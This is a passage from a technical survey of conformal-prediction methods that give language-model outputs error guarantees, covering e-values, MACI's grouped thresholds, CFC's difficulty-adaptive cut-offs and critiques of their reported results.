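3. Choose an error level α̃ in any way at all. The set contains every candidate answer whose own ratio is below 1/α̃, so it misses the correct answer exactly when E is at least 1/α̃.
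4. Let "miss" be 1 if this happens and 0 otherwise. If the set misses, then miss/α̃ = 1/α̃, which is at most E. If it doesn't, miss/α̃ = 0, which is also at most E.
5. Taking averages gives

E[miss/α̃] ≤ 1,

where E[…] denotes an average over calibration sets and new prompts.

The argument holds however α̃ depends on the data. If α̃ is a constant α, the inequality is the ordinary guarantee that the failure rate is at most α. For the user who kept only false answers, the rank-based method gives an average ratio of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n+1), which is about 7.5 when n is 1,000.

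This freedom makes the sets larger. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the e-value method excludes a candidate only if its score is at least 11 times the calibration average. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, a rank-based cut-off would be about 2.3 times the average.

### What a 5% error level can hide

The inequality limits an average over all error levels, so answers with a given announced error level can fail at a different rate. Suppose α̃ is 0.05 for half the prompts and 0.5 for the other half. Each row of the following table meets the guarantee exactly.

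| Failure rate where α̃ = 0.05 | Failure rate where α̃ = 0.5 | Average of miss/α̃ | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 27.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 | 5% |
| 0% | 100% | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 50% |

In the second row, prompts with an announced error level of 5% fail twice as often as announced, but the guarantee still holds because the other prompts never fail. The gap can be larger when fewer prompts have a given error level. If a share q of prompts has error level α and no other prompts fail, their failure rate can be as high as α/q. For example, if only one prompt in 20 has an announced error level of 5%, all of those prompts could fail.

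Level-adaptive prediction with an indicator for each level would allow only the first row, on average over calibration sets. The developer has to choose the level function in advance, but users will then interpret the announced levels correctly.

Gauthier and colleagues approximate the average of miss/α̃ by the overall failure rate divided by the average of α̃, which suggests that coverage is at least 1 minus the average error level. This is reasonable if α̃ varies little, but it is inaccurate in the third row, where the average error level is 27.5% and half of the outputs fail.

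*Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025), by the same team, derives a bound without the approximation. The derivation starts from the fact that the overall failure rate is at most the square root of the average of α̃² times the square root of the average of E². In the example, the first factor is about 0.36, and the second is at least 1 because E has an average of 1. The bound is therefore at least 36%, which is weaker than the 27.5% that the approximation suggests.

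### Small sets of image labels

The first tests of these ideas used image classification, where the list of possible answers is short. In the 2025 paper on e-values, Gauthier and colleagues classified handwritten characters into 62 types. They limited each set to three or five labels and reported the smallest error level that met the limit. In 100 runs with 2,000 calibration examples, coverage was at least 1 minus the average error level.

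The backward method generalizes this to size limits that depend on the data, so that unusual medical cases, for example, can get larger sets. It estimates the average error level by treating each calibration example in turn as if it were new. Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 200 runs for each combination of calibration size and set size. Coverage consistently exceeded 1 minus the average error level. They acknowledge that when the set size is constant, at three for example, it is easier to count how often the top three labels include the correct one in the calibration set.

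*Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) trains a small neural network on the calibration set itself to choose an error level for each image, with one penalty for large prediction sets and another for high error levels. With 100 calibration images and the strongest of three penalties on the error level, the prediction sets averaged 1.63 labels. At a fixed error level equal to the network's average, e-value sets averaged 1.92 labels and standard rank-based sets averaged 1.18.

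The average benefit of adapting the level was therefore smaller than the loss from using e-values. Gauthier and colleagues concede that rank-based methods may be preferable when past cases can be used to predict a suitable level. A chatbot operator with many labelled answers has such cases, which favours the approach of Cherian and colleagues unless users must be free to choose their own level.

### E-scores for language-model answers

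Dhillon and colleagues applied e-values to text by giving each response an e-score, where a low score suggests that the response is correct. For a solution written in steps, they scored the first step alone, the first two steps together, and so on up to the whole solution. A user picks an error level α̃ and keeps every version that scores at or below it. The result counts as a failure if any of the kept versions is wrong.

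The e-score depends on a verifier, a separate model that estimates the probability f that a response is correct. For each calibration prompt i, let f*_i be the highest estimate given to an incorrect response, or 0 if there is none. Then

e-score = (f + f*_1 + … + f*_n) / ((n + 1) × f).

Suppose there are 99 calibration prompts and their f* values sum to 20. A new response with f = 0.9 has an e-score of 20.9/90, or about 0.23. Even a response with f = 1 has an e-score of 0.21, so no user could claim an error level below 21%. Converting the probabilities to odds, f/(1 − f), gives confident responses much larger values and so allows lower e-scores. The team computed e-values from the raw probabilities and from two such transformations, then averaged the three, because an average of e-variables is also an e-variable.

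The first test used ProcessBench, a set of mathematics problems with solutions by 12 openly available language models. Human experts had marked the first wrong step in the solutions. Two other tests used chatbot responses from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 5. One required ratings of at least 4 for both helpfulness and following instructions, and the other required ratings of 5 for both honesty and truthfulness. In each test, the team randomly assigned half of the data to calibration and averaged the results over 100 such splits.

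They simulated two kinds of user. One sets a maximum error level, looks at which responses survive, and then announces the highest score among them. The other decides what fraction of the responses to keep and announces the highest score among those. The second user resembles someone who wants to keep 70% of an answer, although this user keeps partial solutions and not separate claims. (The UltraFeedback tests had only one response per prompt, so they included only the first kind of user.)

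With e-scores, the average of miss/α̃ stayed at or below about 1 for both kinds of user, and the average failure rate was below or close to the average announced error level. With rank-based scores, that average exceeded 1 except when the filter removed everything, and outputs failed more often than announced.

The team also calculated the worst case, in which the user always announces the smallest error level that lets in a wrong response. Real users couldn't do this deliberately, since they don't know which responses are wrong.

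| Test and verifier | Worst-case average of miss/α̃, rank-based scores | Same, combined e-scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen verifier | 7.21 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics, Math-Shepherd verifier | 7.46 | 0.91 |
| Helpfulness and following instructions | 9.60 | 0.94 |
| Honesty and truthfulness | 7.55 | 1.01 |

E-scores generally raise the error level that a user may claim for a given selection, but they did not make it easier to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. Both kinds of score rank responses by the verifier's estimate, so where the same range of cut-offs was available, they offered the same trade-off between excluding wrong responses and keeping correct ones. The more accurate Qwen verifier improved this trade-off for both.

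This guarantee, too, is an average over the whole mix of prompts. ProcessBench ranges from school arithmetic to olympiad problems, but the results pool all of them. A stated error level of 5% could therefore hold on average even if the actual error rate were far above 5% on olympiad problems, as long as it were low enough on easier ones.

### Variable levels in high-stakes use

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, which compares fixed and adaptive levels on the same data, calls adaptive error rates "unsuitable for high-stakes applications requiring a fixed guarantee". A hospital that allows errors in at most 10% of answers can't use the 63% answer about the shingles vaccine, even if the number is clearly displayed. A method can keep the error level fixed and still vary the threshold by prompt, as in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of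 Generations by Large Language Models*.

The main argument for variable levels is that a 90% guarantee is of little use if hardly any text remains. Gauthier and colleagues give the example of a physician who needs a list of seven possible diagnoses for a 99% guarantee, but only three for 98%. Most practitioners would choose the shorter list.

The physician's permitted failure rate in that example rises only from 1% to 2%, but the increase was larger for language models. In the medical test of Cherian and colleagues, raising claim retention from an average of 39% to at least 70% in most answers meant raising the permitted failure rate from 10% to between 15% and 50%. The highest rates applied to the answers with the least reliable claim scores. A fixed level would have cut those answers to a few sentences or nothing. For a question about a drug dose, an empty answer that sends the user to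 a pharmacist may be better than a fuller answer with a higher permitted failure rate.

But this objection applies to choosing levels by retention, which ignores how harmful an error would be. Cherian and colleagues also suggest setting a stricter level for high-stakes prompts and a more lenient one for the rest, and Theorem 3.2 applies to that rule too. A developer could require 99% for questions about doses and 80% for questions about exercise. The stricter level would delete more text and need more calibration data, at least 99 labelled answers about doses if those questions had their own threshold.

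A developer could also keep the retention rule and withhold every answer with an announced level below, say, 80%. If the feature map has an indicator for each band of levels and 80% is a boundary between bands, the announced levels remain accurate on average for the answers users see. Withholding answers by their e-scores does not guarantee this, because the e-value guarantee also averages over the withheld answers.

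## Separate thresholds for topics and risk groups, 2026

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way for a filter to keep more of the text, while the error level stays fixed. The method, MACI, sets a separate threshold for each group of answers, as in Mondrian calibration. It also uses a new rule for where to cut an answer and takes its claim scores from three language models.

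### Multiplying the claim scores

An ordinary filter compares each claim with the threshold separately, however many claims the answer contains. Suppose the filter keeps every claim and each has an independent 95% chance of being true. An answer with two claims then has about a 90% chance (0.95²) of being free of errors, but an answer with ten claims has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰).

MACI ranks an answer's claims from highest to lowest score and multiplies the scores together as it moves down the list. It keeps the longest run of claims from the top whose product is at least the threshold. If the scores are correct probabilities and the claims are independent, this product is the probability that all the claims in the run are true. A threshold of 1 − α then keeps as many claims as possible without letting that probability fall below 1 − α.

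Because the product falls in steps, the filter would usually stop with some of its permitted errors unused. MACI uses them up by randomizing at the boundary. Let τ be the threshold, A the running product of the claims that clear it, and B the product with one more claim. The filter keeps the extra claim with probability (A − τ)/(A − B), which makes the probability of a fully correct output exactly τ. (It is higher if the whole answer clears the threshold.)

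If the scores were perfect, this rule would achieve per-prompt coverage. Real scores are estimates that may be badly wrong, so MACI calibrates the threshold on labelled answers.

### A four-claim answer

Suppose a model answers a question about ibuprofen with four claims.

| Claim | Claim score | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It reduces inflammation | 0.98 | 0.980 |
| It can irritate the stomach | 0.95 | 0.931 |
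| Many people take it with food | 0.90 | 0.838 |
| It never affects blood pressure | 0.60 | 0.503 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the filter always keeps the first two claims, because the product of their scores is 0.931. Adding the third claim would lower the product to 0.838, so the filter keeps it with probability (0.931 − 0.900)/(0.931 − 0.838), or about one in three. If the scores are right, the probability of an error-free output is ⅔ × 0.931 + ⅓ × 0.838 = 0.90.

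Suppose the same answer is in the calibration set, and the labeller marks only the last claim as false. The answer's conformity score is the lowest threshold that removes this claim. Because of the randomization, the score is a random point between 0.503 and 0.838.

The threshold for a group is computed from these conformity scores in the usual way. If the claim scores were correct and the claims independent, the threshold at α = 0.1 would be about 0.90 or slightly lower. If the claim scores are too high for some group, more of its conformity scores are high, and its threshold might be 0.97. The filter would then keep the first claim about ibuprofen but keep the second only about 20% of the time.

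Claims in an answer are often not independent. If a model confuses a scientist with a namesake, most of the biography will be wrong. When claims tend to be true or false together, the product of their individual probabilities understates the chance that they are all true. This can lower retention, but it doesn't affect the coverage guarantee, because calibration doesn't assume that claims are independent. Noh and colleagues found similar retention when the scoring models saw all of an answer's claims together. This shows that the scores depend little on how the models receive the claims, but it doesn't show that errors are independent.

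### Groups based on the wording of an answer

Theorem 2 of the paper guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in each group. The proof uses the same argument about ranks as in Mondrian calibration. The groups can't overlap, but the rule that assigns them can be as complicated as the developer likes, as long as it uses only the prompt and the claims.

The team grouped the answers in each dataset by subject or kind of question and, separately, by a "false-claim risk" index, which software computes from the wording of the prompt and response. Long responses, lists, numbers and words such as "always", "never" or "cure" raise the index, while phrases such as "according to" lower it. The index doesn't use the labels, so a developer can assign a new answer to the low-, medium- or high-risk group before anyone has checked it. The group is known only after the model has answered, but the theorem allows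 this.

The guarantee holds even if the index is unrelated to errors, but the groups would then be of little use. The index did predict errors in medical answers. After a filter without conformal calibration, which kept 97–98% of the claims, 64% of low-risk, 56% of medium-risk and 41% of high-risk answers were free of errors. The index was less informative on biographies, where the figures were 19%, 8% and 8%.

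The published pseudocode differs slightly from the proof. With n calibration answers in a group, the proof uses the conformity score in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, while the pseudocode uses position ⌈n(1−α)⌉. For a group of 500 at α = 0.1, this lowers the guaranteed coverage only from 90% to 89.8%. For a group of five, the pseudocode would use the highest score, which guarantees only 83% coverage, but the proof requires the filter to delete everything.

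### Three models as the scorer

Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 each estimate the probability that a claim is true, and MACI takes a weighted average. It uses labelled answers to fit separate weights for each group, so that the fewest false claims pass at a cut-off that keeps a chosen share of the true ones. The three models often flagged different medical claims as false, so one could catch errors that another missed.

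Theorem 3 links the quality of the scores to retention. It compares the estimated scores with the true probabilities at the same fixed cut-off. The two can disagree about a claim only if its true probability is close to the cut-off or the estimate is far off. If few claims are close to the cut-off, the difference in retention is at most a constant times

(mean squared error of the scores)^(β/(β+2)),

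where a larger β means that fewer claims are close to the cut-off. With β = 1, halving this limit requires scores with an eighth of the squared error. The proof treats each claim separately, so it supports using better scores but doesn't predict how much text the running product will keep.

Scoring claims directly is also faster than frequency scoring, which needs several extra responses to each prompt. For 500 biographies, MACI reportedly took 599 seconds and the method of Cherian and colleagues took 1,644, but the timing test used only Llama for scoring. Querying three models one after another would take roughly three times as long and remove the advantage.

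### Coverage by group

Noh and colleagues compared MACI with Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold and with the feature-based regression of Cherian and colleagues, here at a fixed error level. They used 2,000 answers from each of three collections:

- MedLFQA, with medical questions and about 17 claims per answer;
- WikiBio, the biographies that Cherian and colleagues had collected, with about 27 claims each;
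- ExpertQA, with questions written by 484 specialists in 32 fields and about six claims per answer.

Most of the answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Each of the 30 trials used 1,500 answers for calibration and 500 for testing. An output counted as correct only if it contained no false claims.

The table shows coverage on medical questions at a target of 80%.

| Group | Single threshold | Regression | MACI |
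|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-claim risk | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Medium false-claim risk | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| High false-claim risk | 73% | 78% | 80% |
| Asks for information | 81% | 76% | 80% |
| Asks what something means | 80% | 84% | 79% |
| Asks what to do | 79% | 85% | 80% |

With the single threshold, coverage hardly varied with what the user asked for, but it was 11 percentage points lower for high-risk answers than for low-risk ones. The gap was smaller at stricter targets, but high-risk answers still failed about twice as often as low-risk ones, at 12% against 6% for the 90% target and 6% against 3% for the 95% target.

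In the biographies, the single threshold had 74% coverage for people with few page views and 85% for those with many. MACI had close to 80% coverage in each group, but it kept 36% of the claims about the least-viewed people and 51% of those about the most-viewed.

### Retention and an unreliable comparison

The following table gives overall retention.

| Collection and target | Single threshold | Regression | MACI |
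|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA, 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| MedLFQA, 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| MedLFQA, 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| WikiBio, 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| WikiBio, 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| WikiBio, 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |
| ExpertQA, 80% | 13% | 18% | 45% |
| ExpertQA, 90% | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| ExpertQA, 95% | 13% | 17% | 10% |

The single threshold is a weak baseline here. Mohri and Hashimoto kept about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies at roughly 80% coverage, while the same method kept 2% on WikiBio. Both figures may be right, since the biographies, labels and models differ, but the regression is a stronger baseline to compare MACI against.

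The ExpertQA results warrant more caution. At all three targets, coverage was 91% with the single threshold and 85% with the regression. With random splits, both methods should average at least 95% coverage at the 95% target. Their coverage hardly changed with the target, which suggests a problem in how the methods were applied, perhaps involving tied scores.

At the 80% target on ExpertQA, MACI had 80% coverage and the single threshold had 91%, so MACI's higher retention is partly due to its lower coverage. At the 90% target, where both had about 90% coverage, MACI kept 15% of the claims overall and the single threshold kept 13%. MACI kept 21–22% in each subject group, so the overall figure must come from a separate run with different groups. ExpertQA is the only one of the three collections with labels from human experts, and MACI's advantage on it is much less certain than on the other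 two.

### Which change keeps more claims

MACI changes the claim scores, the cutting rule and the groups together. Two further experiments on the medical answers show part of each change's effect. In the first, every method used frequency scores, and in the second, MACI used its three models but replaced the product with an average. The table shows retention at the 90% target for the three risk groups.

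| Method | Claim scores | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Frequency | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Regression | Frequency | 41% | 39% | 22% |
| MACI | Frequency | 49% | 46% | 36% |
| MACI with an average | Three models | 52% | 46% | 36% |
| MACI | Three models | 52% | 46% | 41% |

The three-model scorer adds between zero and five percentage points. On average across the risk groups, it accounts for about a fifth of MACI's advantage over the regression at this target and just over a third at the 80% target. The rest comes from the cutting rule and the groups.

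Noh and colleagues didn't test separate groups with an ordinary cut-off, which would have isolated the effect of grouping, but that effect can be inferred for the high-risk group at the 80% target. The single threshold kept 6% of the claims there and reached only 73% coverage. An ordinary cut-off for this group alone would have to be stricter to reach 80%, so it could keep no more than 6%. MACI kept 58% with the same frequency scores. Separate thresholds therefore can't explain MACI's gain over the single threshold in this group, so the gain must come from the cutting rule.

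The comparison with the regression supports the same conclusion. In the same test, the regression kept 43% of the claims in high-risk answers, with 78% coverage. Raising its coverage to 80% would probably have required deleting more claims.

Using several claims to decide where to cut matters more than using a product to combine them. An average did just as well in the low- and medium-risk groups at the 90% target, and across all three targets it kept at most five points less than the product. With the same frequency scores, the product and an ordinary cut-off both keep claims from the top of the same ranking, so the product is no better at ranking true claims above false ones, but it can choose a better place to stop in each answer.

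It is also unclear which product the experiments used. An appendix describes code that multiplies the probabilities that claims are false, starting with the least trusted claim. This differs from the main rule, although the appendix presents the two as equivalent. Adding one very doubtful claim to the ibuprofen answer would change the appendix's product from the first step but leave the main rule's running product for the four stronger claims unchanged. Calibration can give valid coverage with either rule, as long as a stricter threshold never keeps more claims. But the argument for keeping as many claims as possible applies only to the main rule.

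### A fixed level against adaptive levels

Noh and colleagues also compared MACI at a fixed 90% target with the level-adaptive method of Cherian and colleagues on the biographies. They set the adaptive method's retention target to MACI's average retention. The adaptive method kept 26% of the claims and had 72% coverage, while MACI kept 28% and had 90% coverage. The adaptive method's coverage was between 71% and 74% in all three page-view groups.

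The adaptive method guarantees only the level stated with each answer, so the 72% doesn't violate its guarantee. It shows how far the level had to fall to keep about a quarter of the text. Some of the 18-point difference in coverage may also come from MACI's better claim scores. A fairer test would use the same scores for both methods.

### Groups missing from the regression's features

The regression guarantees coverage only under weightings built from its feature map, so coverage can fall below the target for a group defined by something else. Suppose the target is 80%, the features are a constant and the length of the response, and half of the responses at every length contain words such as "always". If coverage is 70% for these responses and 90% for the others, it averages 80% at every length. All the regression's guarantees then hold, even though coverage for half of the responses is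 10 points below the target.

The results on medical questions are consistent with this explanation. Response length is part of the risk index and was one of the features that Cherian and colleagues used. The regression reduced the shortfall for high-risk answers from seven points to two, but it had a nine-point gap between requests for information and requests for advice, while the single threshold had almost none. Adjusting the threshold for other features apparently moved errors towards requests for information.

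Noh and colleagues argue that simple linear features can't easily capture groups that depend on meaning. But any software that can sort answers into groups can also supply an indicator for each group. With those indicators in its feature map, the regression would guarantee at least 80% coverage in each group, on average over random splits. Coverage of 76% over 30 splits is too low for that, so the feature map almost certainly had no indicator for requests for information. According to MLAI-Yonsei's *MACI*, the code released with the paper, the regression baseline is a direct copy of the original implementation. The experiment therefore shows that the baseline's features didn't fit the new groups, but it doesn't show that regression can't handle such groups.

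Separate thresholds are simpler to compute, and they give the same guarantee for groups that don't overlap. Regression is more useful when a developer cares about several properties at once. MACI's thresholds for risk groups don't guarantee coverage within a question type, such as requests for information, and the reverse is also true. To cover both with separate thresholds, the developer would need nine groups, one for each combination of three risk levels and three question types. The 1,500 calibration answers would then provide about 167 per group on average, or fewer after the developer sets some aside to fit the weights. A regression with indicators for the risk levels and question types needs only five independent coefficients, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for each combination.

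Regression can also let the threshold change gradually with page views. With separate groups, two people with almost equal page views can have very different thresholds if they fall on either side of a boundary. Regression can guarantee coverage for prompt mixes that shift gradually towards less-viewed people, while MACI needs an extra reweighting step when the mix changes within its groups.

A developer could combine the two approaches, because the regression's coverage proof holds for any conformity score. The score could come from MACI's running product, and the feature map could include indicators for both risk and question type. Noh and colleagues did not test this combination.

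## Thresholds that follow question difficulty, and the choice of features, 2026

MACI gives all the answers in a group the same threshold, so the developer has to define the groups. Two methods from spring 2026 let the threshold vary with the prompt instead. In March, Ye and colleagues published Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), which applies to sets of sampled answers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, from April, adapts the threshold of a claim filter. Both papers report more even coverage than a single threshold gives, but their guarantees differ, and the results depend on the features used to describe each prompt.

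### A cut-off for each question

CFC uses the same conformity score as the paper's single-threshold baseline. A verifier rates each candidate answer from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and the score is the best rating among the correct candidates. On hard questions, correct candidates tend to get worse ratings, so these questions need a looser cut-off.

The cut-off comes from the regression that Gibbs and colleagues developed in 2023, with measures of difficulty as features. For mathematics problems, the measure is T, the average rating of the question's first five candidates, and the feature map contains 1, T and T². Computing T requires no labels, so it can be done for a new question.

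As in the 2023 method, CFC fits a cut-off using a guess at the new question's conformity score, and takes the highest guess that does not exceed its own cut-off. Suppose the fitted cut-off is 0.35 for any guess below 0.35 and 0.36 for any guess above 0.36. The method accepts a guess of 0.20, which is below its cut-off of 0.35, and rejects a guess of 0.50, which is above its cut-off of 0.36. The highest acceptable guess is 0.36, which the paper calls a fixed point because it equals its cut-off. The set then contains every candidate rated 0.36 or better.

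Theorem 4.1 of the paper carries over the 2023 guarantee. With 1, T and T² as features, the guarantee holds for the whole mix of questions and for mixes that shift smoothly towards harder or easier ones, but not for a particular band of difficulty, such as the hardest fifth.

### When no sampled answer is correct

If every candidate is wrong, the question has no correct rating to use as its conformity score. In their simulation, Ye and colleagues set the score to 1, the worst possible rating. This has an awkward consequence. The proof counts an output as a success if the conformity score is no higher than the cut-off, so when the cut-off reaches 1, a set made up entirely of wrong answers counts as a success. The theorem then guarantees the inequality between the two numbers, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. (Their coverage figures for the simulation count only sets that really contain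 one.)

In their image-captioning test, they kept up to two candidate captions for each photograph in the Flickr8k collection. Returning all the candidates gave 97.75% coverage, so no cut-off could meet the 98% and 99% targets they also tried.

The limit on coverage is much lower for obscure facts. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, sampled 50 answers per question and aimed for 90% coverage. Qwen3-8B's samples included a match for the reference answer on 81% of test questions from TriviaQA, 53% from PopQA and 37% from SimpleQA. Coverage equalled these percentages because the prediction sets already included every matching sample. A model four times as large raised the match rate over all six collections only from 61% to 66%.

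A developer can check each group for this problem before offering a guarantee. If m of a group's n calibration prompts have no correct candidate, the threshold rule in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, applied within that group, needs an error level of at least (m + 1)/(n + 1). For example, if 48 of 200 hard questions have no correct candidate, the lowest possible error level is 49/201, or about 24%. According to *Beyond Surface Statistics*, getting below such a limit requires more samples, a different way of sampling or a different way of combining answers.

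Azizi also tried to predict these failures from the question's wording alone. A simple classifier selected questions whose samples would probably contain a match, and these questions had a separate threshold. If a share ρ of the selected questions has no match, coverage among them is between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ, or 70–80% with α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2. In the 78 of 120 runs where the classifier worked well enough to use, average coverage was 74% for the selected questions and 65% for all questions, both far below 90%.

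### Results on simulated, mathematics and trivia questions

The simulation had 10,000 calibration questions and 10,000 test questions, each with 50 candidates and a known difficulty. Ye and colleagues measured coverage in ten equal-sized bins from easy to hard. For the real tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, answered trivia questions and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

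Each cell of the table gives overall coverage, worst-group coverage and the average number of answers returned.

| Method | Simulation, 90% target | GSM8K, 95% target | TriviaQA, 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 90.2%, 57.4%, 16.7 | 95.1%, 79.9%, 4.7 | 80.0%, 65.1%, 1.4 |
| Fixed number of top candidates | 90.6%, 58.2%, 16.0 | 96.4%, 86.5%, 1.0 | 81.6%, 69.7%, 1.8 |
| Learned threshold without the conformal correction | 90.2%, 84.3%, 15.7 | 94.9%, 88.5%, 4.0 | 79.6%, 76.3%, 1.7 |
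| CFC, full set | 90.3%, 88.7%, 15.5 | 95.0%, 88.9%, 4.1 | 79.6%, 76.3%, 1.7 |
| CFC, truncated set | – | 94.8%, 88.5%, 2.4 | 76.2%, 65.4%, 1.2 |
| CFC-PAC, full set | 90.8%, 89.1%, 15.9 | 95.2%, 88.8%, 4.6 | 80.1%, 76.3%, 1.7 |

In the simulation, the single threshold met its target overall but covered only 57.4% of questions in the worst bin. CFC raised this to 88.7%, which is about what we would expect if true coverage were exactly 90% in every bin. With 1,000 test questions per bin, chance alone would bring the lowest of the ten measured figures down to about 88.5%.

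The conformal correction, which includes the new question in the regression, can't be the main reason for the gap between CFC (88.7%) and the learned threshold (84.3%), although Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If each bin has its own threshold and 1,000 calibration questions, adding one more question moves the threshold from the 900th lowest score to the 901st, which changes coverage by about 0.1 percentage points. The learned threshold probably used a less suitable curve or fitting procedure. On TriviaQA, the learned threshold and full CFC had the same figures throughout. The correction matters when there are many features and few examples.

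Three methods reached exactly 76.3% coverage on the hard TriviaQA questions, although one of them aimed for a stricter level than the others. Most likely, only about 76% of these questions had a correct answer among the samples, and all three methods were already returning every candidate for them.

A separate truncation step makes the sets smaller by keeping the accepted candidates in the order the model wrote them, up to and including the one with the best rating. Suppose the cut-off is 0.40, where lower is better, and the candidates, in order, have ratings of 0.35 (wrong), 0.10 (wrong) and 0.20 (correct). The full set contains all three, but truncation drops the third, which is the only correct one. Theorem 4.1 doesn't apply to the truncated set, and on TriviaQA coverage fell to 76.2% overall and 65.4% in the hard group. In the main results tables, "CFC" nevertheless refers to the truncated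 version.

The GSM8K results show a weakness shared by all the threshold methods. Returning only the top-ranked candidate gave 96.4% coverage, while the single threshold had lower coverage even though it returned an average of 4.7 of the five candidates. The verifier was evidently good at ranking answers to the same question, but its ratings weren't comparable between questions, so a threshold could exclude every answer to a hard problem. CFC reduced this effect. Its worst-group coverage was two points higher than when only the top-ranked candidate was returned, but it returned more than twice as many answers. A developer could also require every set to include the top-ranked candidate, since adding an answer never lowers coverage.

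The paper also proves that varying the cut-off can reduce the average number of answers. The proof assumes that each extra point of coverage requires fewer additional candidates on hard questions than on easy ones, which is doubtful when correct candidates are rarer. In the simulation, CFC returned fewer answers than the single threshold at the 90% target but more at all seven lower targets. At 55%, for example, it returned 4.8 answers, compared with 3.3 for the single threshold.

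### What the high-probability theorem promises

CFC-PAC sets its cut-offs using a target error slightly below α. Theorem 4.2 shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration draw, those cut-offs have coverage of at least 1 − α on new questions. The paper calls this conditional coverage, but it is conditional on the calibration data and still averages over questions. This is the same kind of guarantee that Quach and colleagues gave in 2023, and it would hold even if most of the failures were on the hardest questions.

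The margin subtracted from α is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of calibration questions. In the simulation δ was 0.90, so the theorem guaranteed success with a probability of only 10%. At the more usual δ = 0.05, the margin would have been about 5.3 times as large.

The proof also has a gap. It relies on Theorem 4.1 for average coverage, but that theorem is about regression without a penalty, and CFC-PAC penalizes large coefficients. Gibbs and colleagues had shown that such a penalty can push average coverage below 1 − α. The stated certificate therefore doesn't follow from the proof, though the gap may matter little in practice, since measured coverage was close to or above the target in most tests.

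### Groups taken from the method's own features

Worst-group coverage depends on how the groups are defined. On GSM8K and Flickr8k, Ye and colleagues divided questions into five bins by T, the same quantity that sets the cut-off. On TriviaQA, they used two measures, the spread of the sampled answers and the worst verifier rating. A question counted as hard if it ranked near the top on either measure, which put about 7.5% of questions in the hard group. They also used this division as the feature map.

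The tests therefore show that CFC evens out coverage across levels of the measure it uses. They leave open whether coverage is even between topics such as history and sport, or between, for example, two-step and eight-step mathematics problems. Both comparisons could have been made with the existing model outputs.

The same choice affects the comparison of feature maps on TriviaQA, where the target was 70%. The table gives worst-group coverage.

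| Features | CFC, truncated set | CFC-PAC, full set |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of sampled answers | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Worst verifier rating | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Two groups based on both measures | 62.8% | 69.2% |

The single threshold had 49.3% worst-group coverage, so the truncated method did worse with the first feature than a method with no features. The single threshold's figure stays the same whichever feature map CFC uses, which implies that every row is scored on the same two groups. Only the last map had a separate threshold for each of those groups, so the ranking favours it. A fair comparison would score the maps on groups that none of them contains.

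Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, developed a check for uneven coverage that doesn't require the tester to choose groups. The tester trains a classifier to predict, from properties of the prompt, whether each output is correct. If coverage were 1 − α for every prompt, no classifier could do better on fresh data than a constant forecast of 1 − α, so one that reliably does better shows that coverage is uneven.

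With squared errors, the best possible classifier's improvement equals the average squared gap between per-prompt coverage and the target. In the earlier example of common and rare topics, with coverage of 95% and 70% against a 90% target, a classifier that recognizes the two kinds of topic lowers the average squared error by 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.01. A weaker classifier gives a smaller improvement, so the check tends to understate the problem, and a result near zero doesn't prove that coverage is even. Braun and colleagues found that searching for the worst slice of the data, by contrast, exaggerates the problem when test sets are small, because some slices have low coverage by chance.

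### Rescaling scores with prompt embeddings

The April method builds on work by Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*, on predicting several numbers at once. It keeps a single threshold but changes the scale of the scores from prompt to prompt. Each claim gets an uncertainty score, for which lower is better, and the conformity score of an answer is the lowest uncertainty among its false claims. The procedure is:

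1. Convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and compress the list to 32 numbers.
2. On one part of the labelled data, train a small neural network to predict a safe level τ(x) from the embedding. The conformity score should exceed this level with probability 1 − α.
3. On a second part, divide each conformity score by τ(x) and find one threshold for the ratios by ordinary split conformal prediction.
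4. For a new prompt, keep the claims whose uncertainty divided by τ(x) is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose τ(x) is 0.30 for a prompt about an invention and 0.10 for one about a landmark, and the threshold for the ratios is 0.9. The filter then keeps claims with uncertainty up to 0.27 in the first answer and 0.09 in the second.

The theorem guarantees only marginal coverage, as in ordinary split conformal prediction, and would hold even if the network's predictions were random positive numbers. Coverage for a particular prompt depends on how accurate the network is there, and Plassier and colleagues bound the error in terms of this accuracy and the number of calibration examples. The developer doesn't know the accuracy, so they can't use the bound to promise a specific level of coverage for that prompt. CFC's regression, by contrast, guarantees coverage under a short list of weightings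 even if its features predict difficulty badly, apart from the problem of questions with no correct candidate.

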